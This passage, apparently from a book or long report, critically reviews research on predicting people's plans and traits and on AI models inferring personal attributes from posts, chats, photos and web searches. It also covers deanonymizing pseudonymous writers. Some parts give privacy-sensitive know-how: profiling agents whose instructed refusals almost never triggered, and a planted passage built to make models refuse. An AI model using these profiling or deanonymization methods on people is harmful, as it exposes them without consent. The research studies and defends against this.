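Online purchases are similarly hard to predict because most visits to a shop's website don't lead to one. Suppose that 2% of visits lead to a purchase, and that a program flags 70% of those visits and 10% of the others. In 10,000 visits, it will flag 140 that lead to a purchase and 980 that don't, so only 12.5% of its flags will be correct. That is still over six times the base rate, which is plenty for deciding whom to offer a discount.

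### The Target pregnancy story

A purchase is easier to predict if the person has already started preparing for it. The most famous example is Target, an American retail chain that is supposed to have discovered a teenager's pregnancy before her father did. Pregnancy is a present condition, but Target wanted to detect it because of the shopping that would follow.

The story comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article. The story has two parts, based on very different evidence. The first is an account of the method, drawn largely from interviews with Andrew Pole, a Target statistician who had also described the project at a 2010 conference.

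Where it could, Target gave each shopper an ID number and linked their purchases to it. Pole began with women who had joined the company's baby-shower registry and given their due dates. His team looked for changes in what these women bought as the date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole combined purchases of about 25 products into a pregnancy score and also estimated the due date. He then applied the method to every regular female shopper in Target's database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

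The second part is the anecdote, in which a man went into a Target store near Minneapolis about a year later and complained that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had since learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg got this from an employee who had taken part in the conversation. He names neither the father nor the daughter, and nothing in the article shows that the pregnancy score was the reason she got the coupons. A Forbes headline nevertheless presented the story as fact, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Report 1546* includes the word "allegedly".

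Target never published how often the score was right. The 87% chance of pregnancy in Duhigg's article comes from a Target employee's example of a fictional shopper. The company told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but would not say which ones.

A count of "tens of thousands" of women reveals little about the list's accuracy. Suppose Target scored a million women, of whom 4% were pregnant, and flagged half of the pregnant women. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the list would have 39,200 names, 51% of them correct. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the list would have 68,000 names, only 29% of them correct.

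The registry is also an imperfect test because Target's marketers had asked for a way to identify pregnant women who did not want the company to know. Women who join the registry have chosen to tell Target, and they may buy more of their baby supplies there. A teenager hiding a pregnancy might buy none of the 25 products, or buy them elsewhere.

Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole spoke, doubts that the score identified the teenager. One of his reasons, reported in Piatetsky (2014), *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, is that Target hid its baby advertisements among those for unrelated products, such as lawn mowers, so a mailing based on the score should not have alarmed her father. But Duhigg says that Target started mixing the advertisements only after some women had reacted badly to early tests, and the teenager's mailing could have been part of those tests.

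Piatetsky also quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who offers a different explanation for the mixing. Fung thinks Target did it because many of the coupons would go to women who weren't pregnant. Both motives could be real, and both suggest that the company expected trouble if it acted too openly on the score.

Even coupons sent at random would sometimes reach a pregnant teenager. If her father complained and then had to apologise, people would repeat the story for years. A father whose daughter was not pregnant would also complain, but few people would hear about it.

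Pregnancy does change what people buy, and a score based on those changes could well have been useful for choosing whom to send coupons. But the anecdote cannot show how accurate the score was.

### When people state their plans

Pole's most reliable data came from women who had told Target when their babies were due. Searches can be almost as direct. If Anna searches for "second-hand kayak near me", her intention is clear from the query alone, without a list of 25 products to infer it from. The people who wrote in Bing searches that they had just been diagnosed with pancreatic cancer were similarly direct.

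A search is strong evidence of interest, but weaker evidence that a purchase will follow. Anna may be looking on Ben's behalf, or she may lose interest when she sees the prices. She may also have bought a kayak already and want to know whether she overpaid.

### What 160 teams could not predict

The most thorough test of predicting outcomes years away is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Narayanan and Kapoor use in their argument about the limits of prediction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families from a long-running study. The data included nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine.

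The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers withheld the outcomes for some families and tested every team's predictions against them.

The best predictions explained about 20% of the variance in grades and material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes. For grades, that is enough to identify which of two randomly chosen children had the higher grades about 65% of the time.

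The organisers compared these results with a simple formula that used only four facts about each family, such as the mother's education and an earlier measure of the outcome. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the technique. This suggests that the information needed was missing from the data, or did not exist yet when the child was nine.

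The result applies to survey data on a few thousand families. A survey may miss things that daily records would show, and complex methods often need data on far more people. Salganik and colleagues therefore wrote of practical limits "in some settings".

### Predicting deaths in Denmark

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same kind of problem with much more data, from Danish national registers that cover about six million people. The registers recorded jobs, income, working hours, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. The researchers turned each life into a sequence of events, much like words in a text, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences. They then used it to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

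Reports that life2vec could predict death with 78% accuracy quickly spread around the world, but the model doesn't predict the date of anyone's death. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the researcher Sune Lehmann spent his winter holiday correcting misconceptions after one newspaper credited the model with "eerily exact accuracy".

The exact accuracy figure is 78.8%, and it applies to an artificial group in which half the people died. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), which developed the model, explains in an FAQ that it used such a group because more than 95% of the people it studied, who were aged 35 to 65, survived the four years. A program that always predicted survival would therefore have been right more than 95% of the time without identifying any deaths. In the artificial group, the same program would score 50%.

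The 78.8% figure shows that life2vec had learned something, but a person flagged by the model does not have a 78.8% chance of dying. Suppose the model correctly classified 78.8% of those who died and 78.8% of those who survived. The table applies these rates to 10,000 people.

| Share who die within four years | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,940 | 1,060 | 79% |
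| 5% | 394 | 2,014 | 16% |
| 2% | 158 | 2,078 | 7% |

More than 95% survived, so the second row is already generous. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher, says in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that she would not quit her job and go to the Bahamas because of such a prediction. The statistician Michael Ludkovski points out in the same article that actuaries give each person a level of risk instead of predicting whether they will live or die. A reliable estimate that someone's risk is three times the average could be very valuable to an insurer, even though that person would probably survive.

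Savcisens and colleagues compared life2vec with simpler methods on the same task.

| Method | What it used | Accuracy in a balanced group |
|---|---|---|
| Life table | Age and sex | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression | Counts of each kind of event | 63.9% |
| Simple neural network | Counts of each kind of event | 76.8% |
| Older type of sequence model | Events in order | 77.8% |
| life2vec | Events in order | 78.8% |

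Age and sex predicted death poorly, partly because the study excluded old people, who are much more likely to die. Most of the improvement came from the detailed records and a method flexible enough to combine them. Putting the events in order and using a newer kind of model added only two percentage points over a simple neural network that used event counts.

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and argue that detailed data make individual lives more predictable. That may be true, but the two studies tried to predict different things. People who die before 65 have often been ill for some time, and life2vec did better on people with more hospital records. It may therefore have been detecting existing illnesses, which is more like detecting a plan than forecasting a distant event. It also correctly predicted fewer of the deaths that came later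 in the four years. Of five deaths that it had rated particularly unlikely, two were accidents and one was a heart attack.

Emigration, which people usually plan, was no easier to predict from the registers. Life2vec scored 73.1% in a balanced group, compared with 71.4% for the older sequence model. The registers record jobs and hospital visits, but not searches for flats abroad. How well a plan can be predicted depends on whether the preparations leave traces in the data that someone holds.

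### Newer models of whole lives

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took a language model already trained on general text and trained it further on such life histories from about 65,000 people in a German household survey. The histories described events such as degrees, job changes, marriages, births and diagnoses in words, so the model could draw on what it had already learned about, say, apprenticeships. This reduced the number of life histories it needed.

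Liu and colleagues cut each history at a random point and had a model predict the next event. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the best older method (58.2%). It was much better at timing, getting both the event and the person's age at the event right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best older method. They call this a threefold improvement, but it is closer to 2.4-fold.

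Death remained hard to predict. When it was the next event, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the best older method. When the model was wrong, it usually predicted a medical diagnosis instead, which is a reasonable mistake but would still matter to an insurer.

Accuracy also fell when the model had to predict further ahead. When it correctly guessed the next event, its estimate of the person's age was off by an average of 1.15 years. When the researchers named a later event and asked when it would happen, the average error was 4.2 years. None of these tests covered eviction or most of the other outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, so they do not show whether language models can overcome the limits found there.

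The model did better at predicting which types of event would occur in the rest of a person's recorded life, a period that averaged 23 years. Of all the types of event that appeared in either the predicted list or the actual one, about 63% appeared in both. For one particular future year, the overlap was only 43%. Many lives contain the same events, so a program can predict that a 20-year-old will finish a degree, marry and have children with little information about that person. It needs far more information to predict the year of the wedding.

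## Whether language models infer more than earlier methods

Like LifeSentence, most of the predictors described so far had to learn from labelled examples, meaning people whose answers the researchers already had, with a separate set of answers for each attribute. A general language model has already learned a great deal about people and places from its training text, so anyone can give it a stranger's posts and ask where the writer lives.

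*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a hook turn. OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there often make this unusual turn. An older predictor could have learned the connection only if enough labelled posts from people in Melbourne had mentioned hook turns.

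A language model's general knowledge can sometimes replace training for a specific task. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90% of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best program in a 2018 contest on the same kind of data had reached 82% after training on 3,000 labelled users. The comparison is approximate because Staab and colleagues did not have the contest's test set and tested GPT-4 on part of the contest's training set. They also asked GPT-4 to guess a missing fact in a census record from other facts, such as occupation and area. For sex, income and place of birth, it did almost as well as a program trained on about 100,000 records.

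### How weak clues combine

Much of a language model's advantage comes from using many different weak clues. Suppose that 1% of a forum's users live in Melbourne, and that one user mentions a hook turn, trams and Australian football. Each clue's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among users who live in Melbourne than among those who don't.

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each independent clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

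| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Hook turn | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Trams | 5 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Australian football | 3 | 300 to 99 | 75% |

Even the strongest clue leaves Melbourne unlikely by itself, but the three together make it a good bet.

The 75% is too high if the clues are related. A transport enthusiast in London might mention all three after a single holiday in Melbourne. Among people who mention hook turns, Melbourne residents might be only 1.5 times as likely as others to mention trams, and only twice as likely to mention football. The combined ratio would then be 20 × 1.5 × 2 = 60 instead of 300, and the probability would be 38%. If the second and third clues added nothing, the probability would stay at 17%. Clues from one person's posts are often related, so an inference based on a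 long list of them may be much less certain than it looks.

### Guessing facts from Reddit comments

For their main test, Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes of each user. The team then gave the comments to nine language models and compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 human labels that were at least fairly certain.

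GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 51%.

| Attribute | Profiles with a confident label | GPT-4's first guess matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 (54%) | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 (8%) | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 (32%) | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 (45%) | 86.2% |
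| Age | 120 (23%) | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 (14%) | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 (22%) | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 (8%) | 62.5% |

The labelling took the two researchers 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in under half an hour for about $20. At that price, someone could profile everyone on a forum, whereas previously they would have had to pick a few people to investigate.

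### What the Reddit test leaves out

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with labels assigned by two researchers, who did not check them with the Reddit users. If a man tells a joke in his wife's voice, the researchers and GPT-4 may both take him for a woman, and the test will count GPT-4's answer as correct. The researchers agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes they both labelled, but they could have made the same mistakes.

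The test also leaves out any attribute the readers couldn't work out. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible questions, and only about a quarter had a confident label. GPT-4 matched roughly 911 of these labels, or 22% of all the questions. It may also have been right about some questions without a confident label, but there was no way to check. The share would probably be lower for ordinary Reddit users, because the researchers took comments only from communities where people were likely to reveal personal facts.

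Some attributes are also easy to guess without any clues, by always giving the most common answer. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote Reddit-style texts to hide personal attributes. A model still guessed the writer's income correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the original texts. Either the rewriting missed the clues to income, or the model was mostly guessing common answers even for the original texts.

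Researchers rarely publish real profiles, so many later studies use invented ones. Typically, a language model writes comments as a made-up person and includes hints about that person. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on 525 invented examples that Staab and colleagues released, lower than on the real comments, so invented hints aren't necessarily easier to interpret. But invented profiles can't show how often real people leave hints, which is a more serious problem than how easy the hints are.

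The real comments might also have been in a model's training data. To check, Staab and colleagues gave several models the beginnings of 720 long comments and asked the models to complete them. The models reproduced little except well-known jokes, quotations and web addresses. They had evidently not memorised the comments word for word, though they could still have learned something about the writers.

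People's statements about themselves are a better standard than a reader's guesses. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple programs of the older kind on Reddit users' comments to predict attributes those users had stated. They measured the gain over always guessing the most common answer, with 1 as a perfect score. The average gain was about 0.25 for sex and for being from the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality categories. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers first searched for the communities and traits that looked most promising.

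Their results also varied a lot between communities. Comments about personal finance revealed more than comments in a forum devoted to one personality type, perhaps because people asking for advice about money describe their circumstances.

### Agents that search the web

A model with access to the web can look up what a person's posts don't reveal. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose searches and read the results. They gave it only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, then checked by hand every fact it reported.

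| Who or what did the search | Facts per person | Facts that were correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web access | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3 but would have contained about seven false statements, whereas the human experts made no mistakes. GPT-4o got nothing right without web access, so the facts must have come from web pages and not from the model's memory.

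Most of the information in the profiles was collected rather than inferred. Achievements and online accounts made up the largest part, and university pages and professional sites often list these openly. Computer scientists also have more of this material online than most people.

A second test addressed that problem by having 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations check the results themselves. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, reported an average of 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Some of these facts were not stated in any post and had to be inferred. For example, one volunteer had posted from cafés near work during the week, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was.

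Chen and colleagues also tested whether such profiles would help an advertiser. Volunteers saw ten product suggestions and picked the five most appealing, without knowing where each came from. When half the suggestions used the agent's profile and half used no information about the person, the profile-based ones received 87% of the picks, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their share fell to 70% when the competing suggestions came from the same model with ordinary web search and more time to reason. The test did not include a competitor with access to the person's searches and purchases, so an advertiser that already has such data might gain less from the profiles.

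### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people write under invented names and assume that nobody will bother to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They found 987 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, they had language models look for each person among about 89,000 accounts. The system could decline to answer if no account seemed a convincing match.

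When the researchers set the system to be right in 99% of the cases where it gave an answer, it correctly linked 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method. The older method was a weak comparison, because its inventors had designed it to match lists of film ratings and the researchers had to adapt it to schools, employers and programming languages. But its failure illustrates the main change, which is that language models can compare ordinary writing, while older methods needed data in neat columns.

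People who have written more are easier to match. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit film fan's activity into two sets, as if the person had two accounts, and tried to match the sets using only the person's opinions of films. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it linked 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

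People who link their forum account to LinkedIn evidently aren't trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their comments than people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could therefore overstate how many people the method would identify. A smaller test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, an agent apparently identified nine, and it gave names that did not fit for two others. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so these numbers are uncertain too.

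The 99% figure also depends on every person having an account to find. Suppose a system correctly links 45% of the people who have one, links another 0.5% of them to the wrong account, and wrongly names an account for 1% of the people who have none. If everybody has an account, 99% of its answers will be correct. If only 100 people in 10,000 have one, it will produce 45 correct links and about 100 wrong ones, so 31% of its answers will be correct.

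Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a stricter setting would still find 9% of the matches, and 90% of the links it made would be correct. This would require no more than about one false link per million people without a match. They tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate.

Newer models can sometimes name a writer without a second account to compare. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers gave models anonymous reviews of scientific papers and asked who had written them, without providing web access or a list of candidates. The test used 15,136 unpublished reviews by 3,342 people for a machine-learning conference in 2020, according to 一水's article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (2026). One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and so had access to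 the names.

| Model | Reviews whose author it named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

一水 also reports that Fable 5.2 named the author of 56% of 398 private reviews from other conferences, and of 68% of the longer, regular reviews among them. The reviews were unpublished, so the models can't have memorised them. Accuracy depended on how familiar a model was with the writer, presumably from papers or posts in its training data, so people who have published little are much harder to identify.

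This result differs in kind from the 2023 Reddit test, in which GPT-4 mostly did what a patient reader could do, but faster and at lower cost. Few people could identify the author of an unsigned review from among thousands of researchers.

### What photographs add

Current models can also analyse pictures. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research in which models inferred people's location, wealth and lifestyle from ordinary-looking photographs. Clues from several photographs can be combined, just as clues in text can. A bus stop, a school badge and the view from a window may each fit thousands of homes, but together they may fit only a few.

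*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented profiles, first with text alone and then with pictures added. For sex, the average score rose from 19 to 93 out of 100. The size of this increase is misleading because random guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 19 suggests that the models often gave no answer when they had only text. The high score with pictures is also unsurprising, since a photograph of a person reveals their sex.

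Harder inferences require a model to connect the contents of a picture with other information. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 36 private attributes and concluded that the main danger came from such reasoning, more than from recognising what was in the picture. That would explain why models could become better at profiling people as their general abilities improve, even if nobody trained them to do it.

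### Personality from conversations and essays

Sceptics can accept most of these results, because a single phrase may reveal a person's city or employer. Personality is a harder test, because no phrase identifies an extravert the way "hook turn" identifies a driver from Melbourne, and most clues to a trait have likelihood ratios close to 1. Suppose a writer's posts contain ten independent clues, each 1.1 times as common among people in the upper half for extraversion as among the rest. Together they would raise the chance that the writer is in the upper half from 50% to 72%, or by less if the clues were related.

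*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated the Big Five traits of the 518 people in the final sample, who had also answered a ten-question personality questionnaire in the same session. The highest correlation with the questionnaire was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. The extraversion estimates from Meta's model had a slight negative correlation with the questionnaire (−0.10).

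The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which limits how well any method could do. But even if people's scores correlated at only 0.5 when they took it twice, correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.25 to just 0.35. When the researchers repeated the test with a version of GPT-4, the model gave nearly the same scores each time. Someone who asked a chatbot about a friend's personality three times could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

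Results were similarly weak for essays and social media posts. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and four small models whether each of the five traits was present or absent in a text. None of the models beat the strongest earlier systems. On the essays, those systems had typically been right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models sometimes had little text to judge from, since half of the Reddit texts were no longer than 25 words. One of the two sets of instructions also told the models to judge the text and not the writer, although the labels described the writer.

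Models do better when they can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before filling in a 50-question questionnaire. Correlations between the model's estimates and the questionnaire results ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true figure for extraversion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77.

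The table compares this result with the interviews and two earlier studies, one cited by Matšenas and colleagues and the other by Di Cursi and colleagues.

| What the model worked from | Model | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about recent experiences | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.25 at best |
| Facebook posts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Chats in which it tried to assess personality | GPT-4 | 0.44–0.45 on average |
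| Twenty chats designed to reveal personality | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38–0.58 |

Personality predictions from Facebook Likes had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, so language models have not clearly beaten older methods on text that people wrote for other purposes. They can, however, come close without any labelled examples. The higher figures come from conversations designed to bring out personality. One of the 20 chats asked whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. This is close to a questionnaire item on extraversion, so the answer is no longer a trace left by accident.

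People who know a writer may still judge the writer's personality better than a language model does. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study of 155 Czechs who each wrote four short texts. Both the writers' partners and strangers who rated them judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also tended to rate people highly on every trait.

None of these personality studies tested a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, and several used small, cheap ones. A stronger model might pick up subtler clues, and the recent jump in models' ability to identify who wrote a text shows how quickly results in this field can go out of date. But if a short interview contains little information about someone's conscientiousness, even a better model can't infer much about it from that interview.

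### Deleting names and rewriting text

Deleting names, places and dates from a text only partly protects its writer. Staab and colleagues removed these with a commercial Microsoft tool, along with ages, organisations and amounts of money, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the attributes that human readers had found easiest, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest ones, though there were few of these. Such tools detect place names like "Melbourne" but not phrases like "hook turn" that suggest the place indirectly.

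Rewriting the whole text can remove subtler clues. Shen and colleagues compared several methods by having a strong model guess eight attributes from each method's output. They also scored how much of the meaning survived and how readable the text was. The table gives their results for one set of Reddit-style texts.

| Treatment | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
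| None | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Masking names, places and numbers | 41.1% | 79% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing | 61.4% | 94% | 97% |
| Rewriting until a model struggles to guess | 36.5% | 83% | 100% |
| Rewriting, but keeping details the writer needs | 35.3% | 96% | 100% |

Simple paraphrasing barely helped, because it changes the words but keeps the clues. The last method in the table, the researchers' own, looks best there. On a second set of texts, however, it left 41% of attributes guessable, compared with 33% for the method above it, though that method again lost more of the meaning. Someone asking how to avoid a bad junction in Melbourne has to name the city, so no method could fully hide the location without making the question useless.

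The averages conceal large differences between attributes. With the researchers' own method, correct guesses of location fell from 59% to 10%, but correct guesses of sex fell only from 89% to 73%. An attribute with only two possible answers is always fairly easy to guess.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to stop models from answering at all. They rewrote the text and added a short passage that causes a model to refuse. This reduced correct guesses from about 50% to below 5% on models whose inner workings are public. They could not tailor the passage to closed models such as GPT-4o, so they only rewrote the text for those. The passage also doesn't prevent a human reader from making the same guesses, and someone who noticed it could delete it before asking the model again.

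Companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but profiling consists largely of ordinary tasks such as searching and summarising. Chen and colleagues instructed four models to refuse tasks that invaded privacy. The models never refused at nearly every stage of the agent's work, and the highest refusal rate was 7%, for one model at one stage.

Some people may unintentionally hide personal traits by having a language model polish their writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that variation in the writing's complexity fell by 21% to 50% after polishing. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that the edited texts were a poorer guide to the writers' personal traits. But the polishing kept the main content, so a complaint about a hook turn would still point to Melbourne.

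Rewriting text with a model that runs on a company's servers reveals the original to that company. Rewriting also protects only text that a person has not yet published, because other people may already have copied or archived their old posts. A model that learned their style from those posts may be able to link their later writing to them.

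## What an assistant that holds a person's data can infer

A company whose assistant rewrites someone's posts may also have months of that person's other conversations, and some assistants can access mail, calendars, files or the screen. A person's own assistant starts with far more information, most of it unpublished, than the web-searching agent that Chen and colleagues built, which started with only a name and an employer.

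Much of the data an assistant holds includes people's reasons and plans. If Anna looks at a kayak in an online shop, a tracker records the page and the time, and companies have to guess why she was there. If she asks an assistant to find a stable second-hand kayak for her father, who has had a hip operation, before his birthday in May, the request includes the reason, the deadline and a fact about her father's health.

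People often give assistants such details. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A quarter of those messages were about work or education, 19% about habits and 12% about mood or personality. Only 1.5% revealed an age and 0.3% a gender.

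An assistant that can see a person's screen can infer things about their life that they haven't told it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) presents a system that turns screenshots and other records of computer activity into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it can infer from messages with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. According to *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), most such systems infer only what someone is doing in one task or session, or rely on the user to state any longer-term goal.

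### How stored material reaches the model

A language model normally learns about a user from the text it receives each time it answers, not by changing its internal settings. The software around the model assembles this text, called the context, from the company's instructions, the current conversation and any stored material. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a set of memories about the user at the start of each conversation. An assistant can also fetch material when a request calls for it. If Anna asks when her train leaves, it might search her mail and copy the ticket into the context.

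An assistant's memories of a user can be short notes, such as "user is vegetarian", or a summary of many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a newer version of ChatGPT's memory, in which a background process combines information from many chats and is meant to keep it up to date.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory, which records something the user said, from an inference, which goes beyond it. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The memory is that she wanted the email. From it, a model could infer something about her health, her position at work and how she gets on with her manager.

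A model can infer things about a person while it writes an answer, even if the conclusions were never stored. A list of saved memories doesn't show everything a model could conclude from them. Deleting a stored conclusion may also do little to stop a model from drawing it again. If Alice deleted a note saying she was under stress at work but kept her conversations about sick leave, a model could reach the same conclusion the next time it read them.

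### What a model could infer from chat histories

Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves directly, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer the age, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The table gives the share of each group that the model identified correctly.

| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
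|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

These figures imply that the model was right about gender for 76% of users, compared with 66% for always guessing "man". It was right about age for 52%, compared with 40% for always guessing 25–34. The improvement over guessing was much larger for country, at 81% compared with 43%, partly because writing in Portuguese identifies Brazilians.

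Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to label people who asked technical questions as men, and fluent English speakers as Americans. A woman who asks about Linux could therefore share a lot of data and still get the wrong profile.

The researchers also tested how much more a conversation reveals than a search history. They had Google and YouTube histories as well as chats for 212 of the Indian users. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others.

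| Attribute | ChatGPT conversations | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Neither conversations nor searches were clearly better overall, and with only 212 people, some of the smaller differences could be chance. The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 82% of the group were men and always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74. On this evidence, a company can infer about as much about someone's basic demographics from their chats as from their searches. But the test did not cover people's reasons and plans, where conversations should have the biggest advantage.

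### Personality and depression

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a small language model on 62,090 chats donated by 668 ChatGPT users. The model sorted people into three levels on each of the Big Five traits. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model was correct up to 61% of the time and did better for people with longer histories. It did well on agreeableness and emotional stability and badly on conscientiousness.

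The 61% figure is the best of many results. For extraversion, accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. If the three levels were equally common and the baseline was guessing, accuracy rose from 33% to 48%. A predictor with a correlation of 0.4, the level reached with Facebook Likes and phone logs, would put about 45% of people in the right third. So even these personal chats may reveal extraversion only about as well as Likes and phone logs do.

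Ordinary requests probably reveal less. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found a correlation of about 0.12 when a chatbot behaved like a normal assistant, compared with 0.44 when it tried to draw out the user's personality.

The result for depression is weaker still. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their histories and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms talked about mental health more often (5.7% of conversations versus 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% versus 9.7%).

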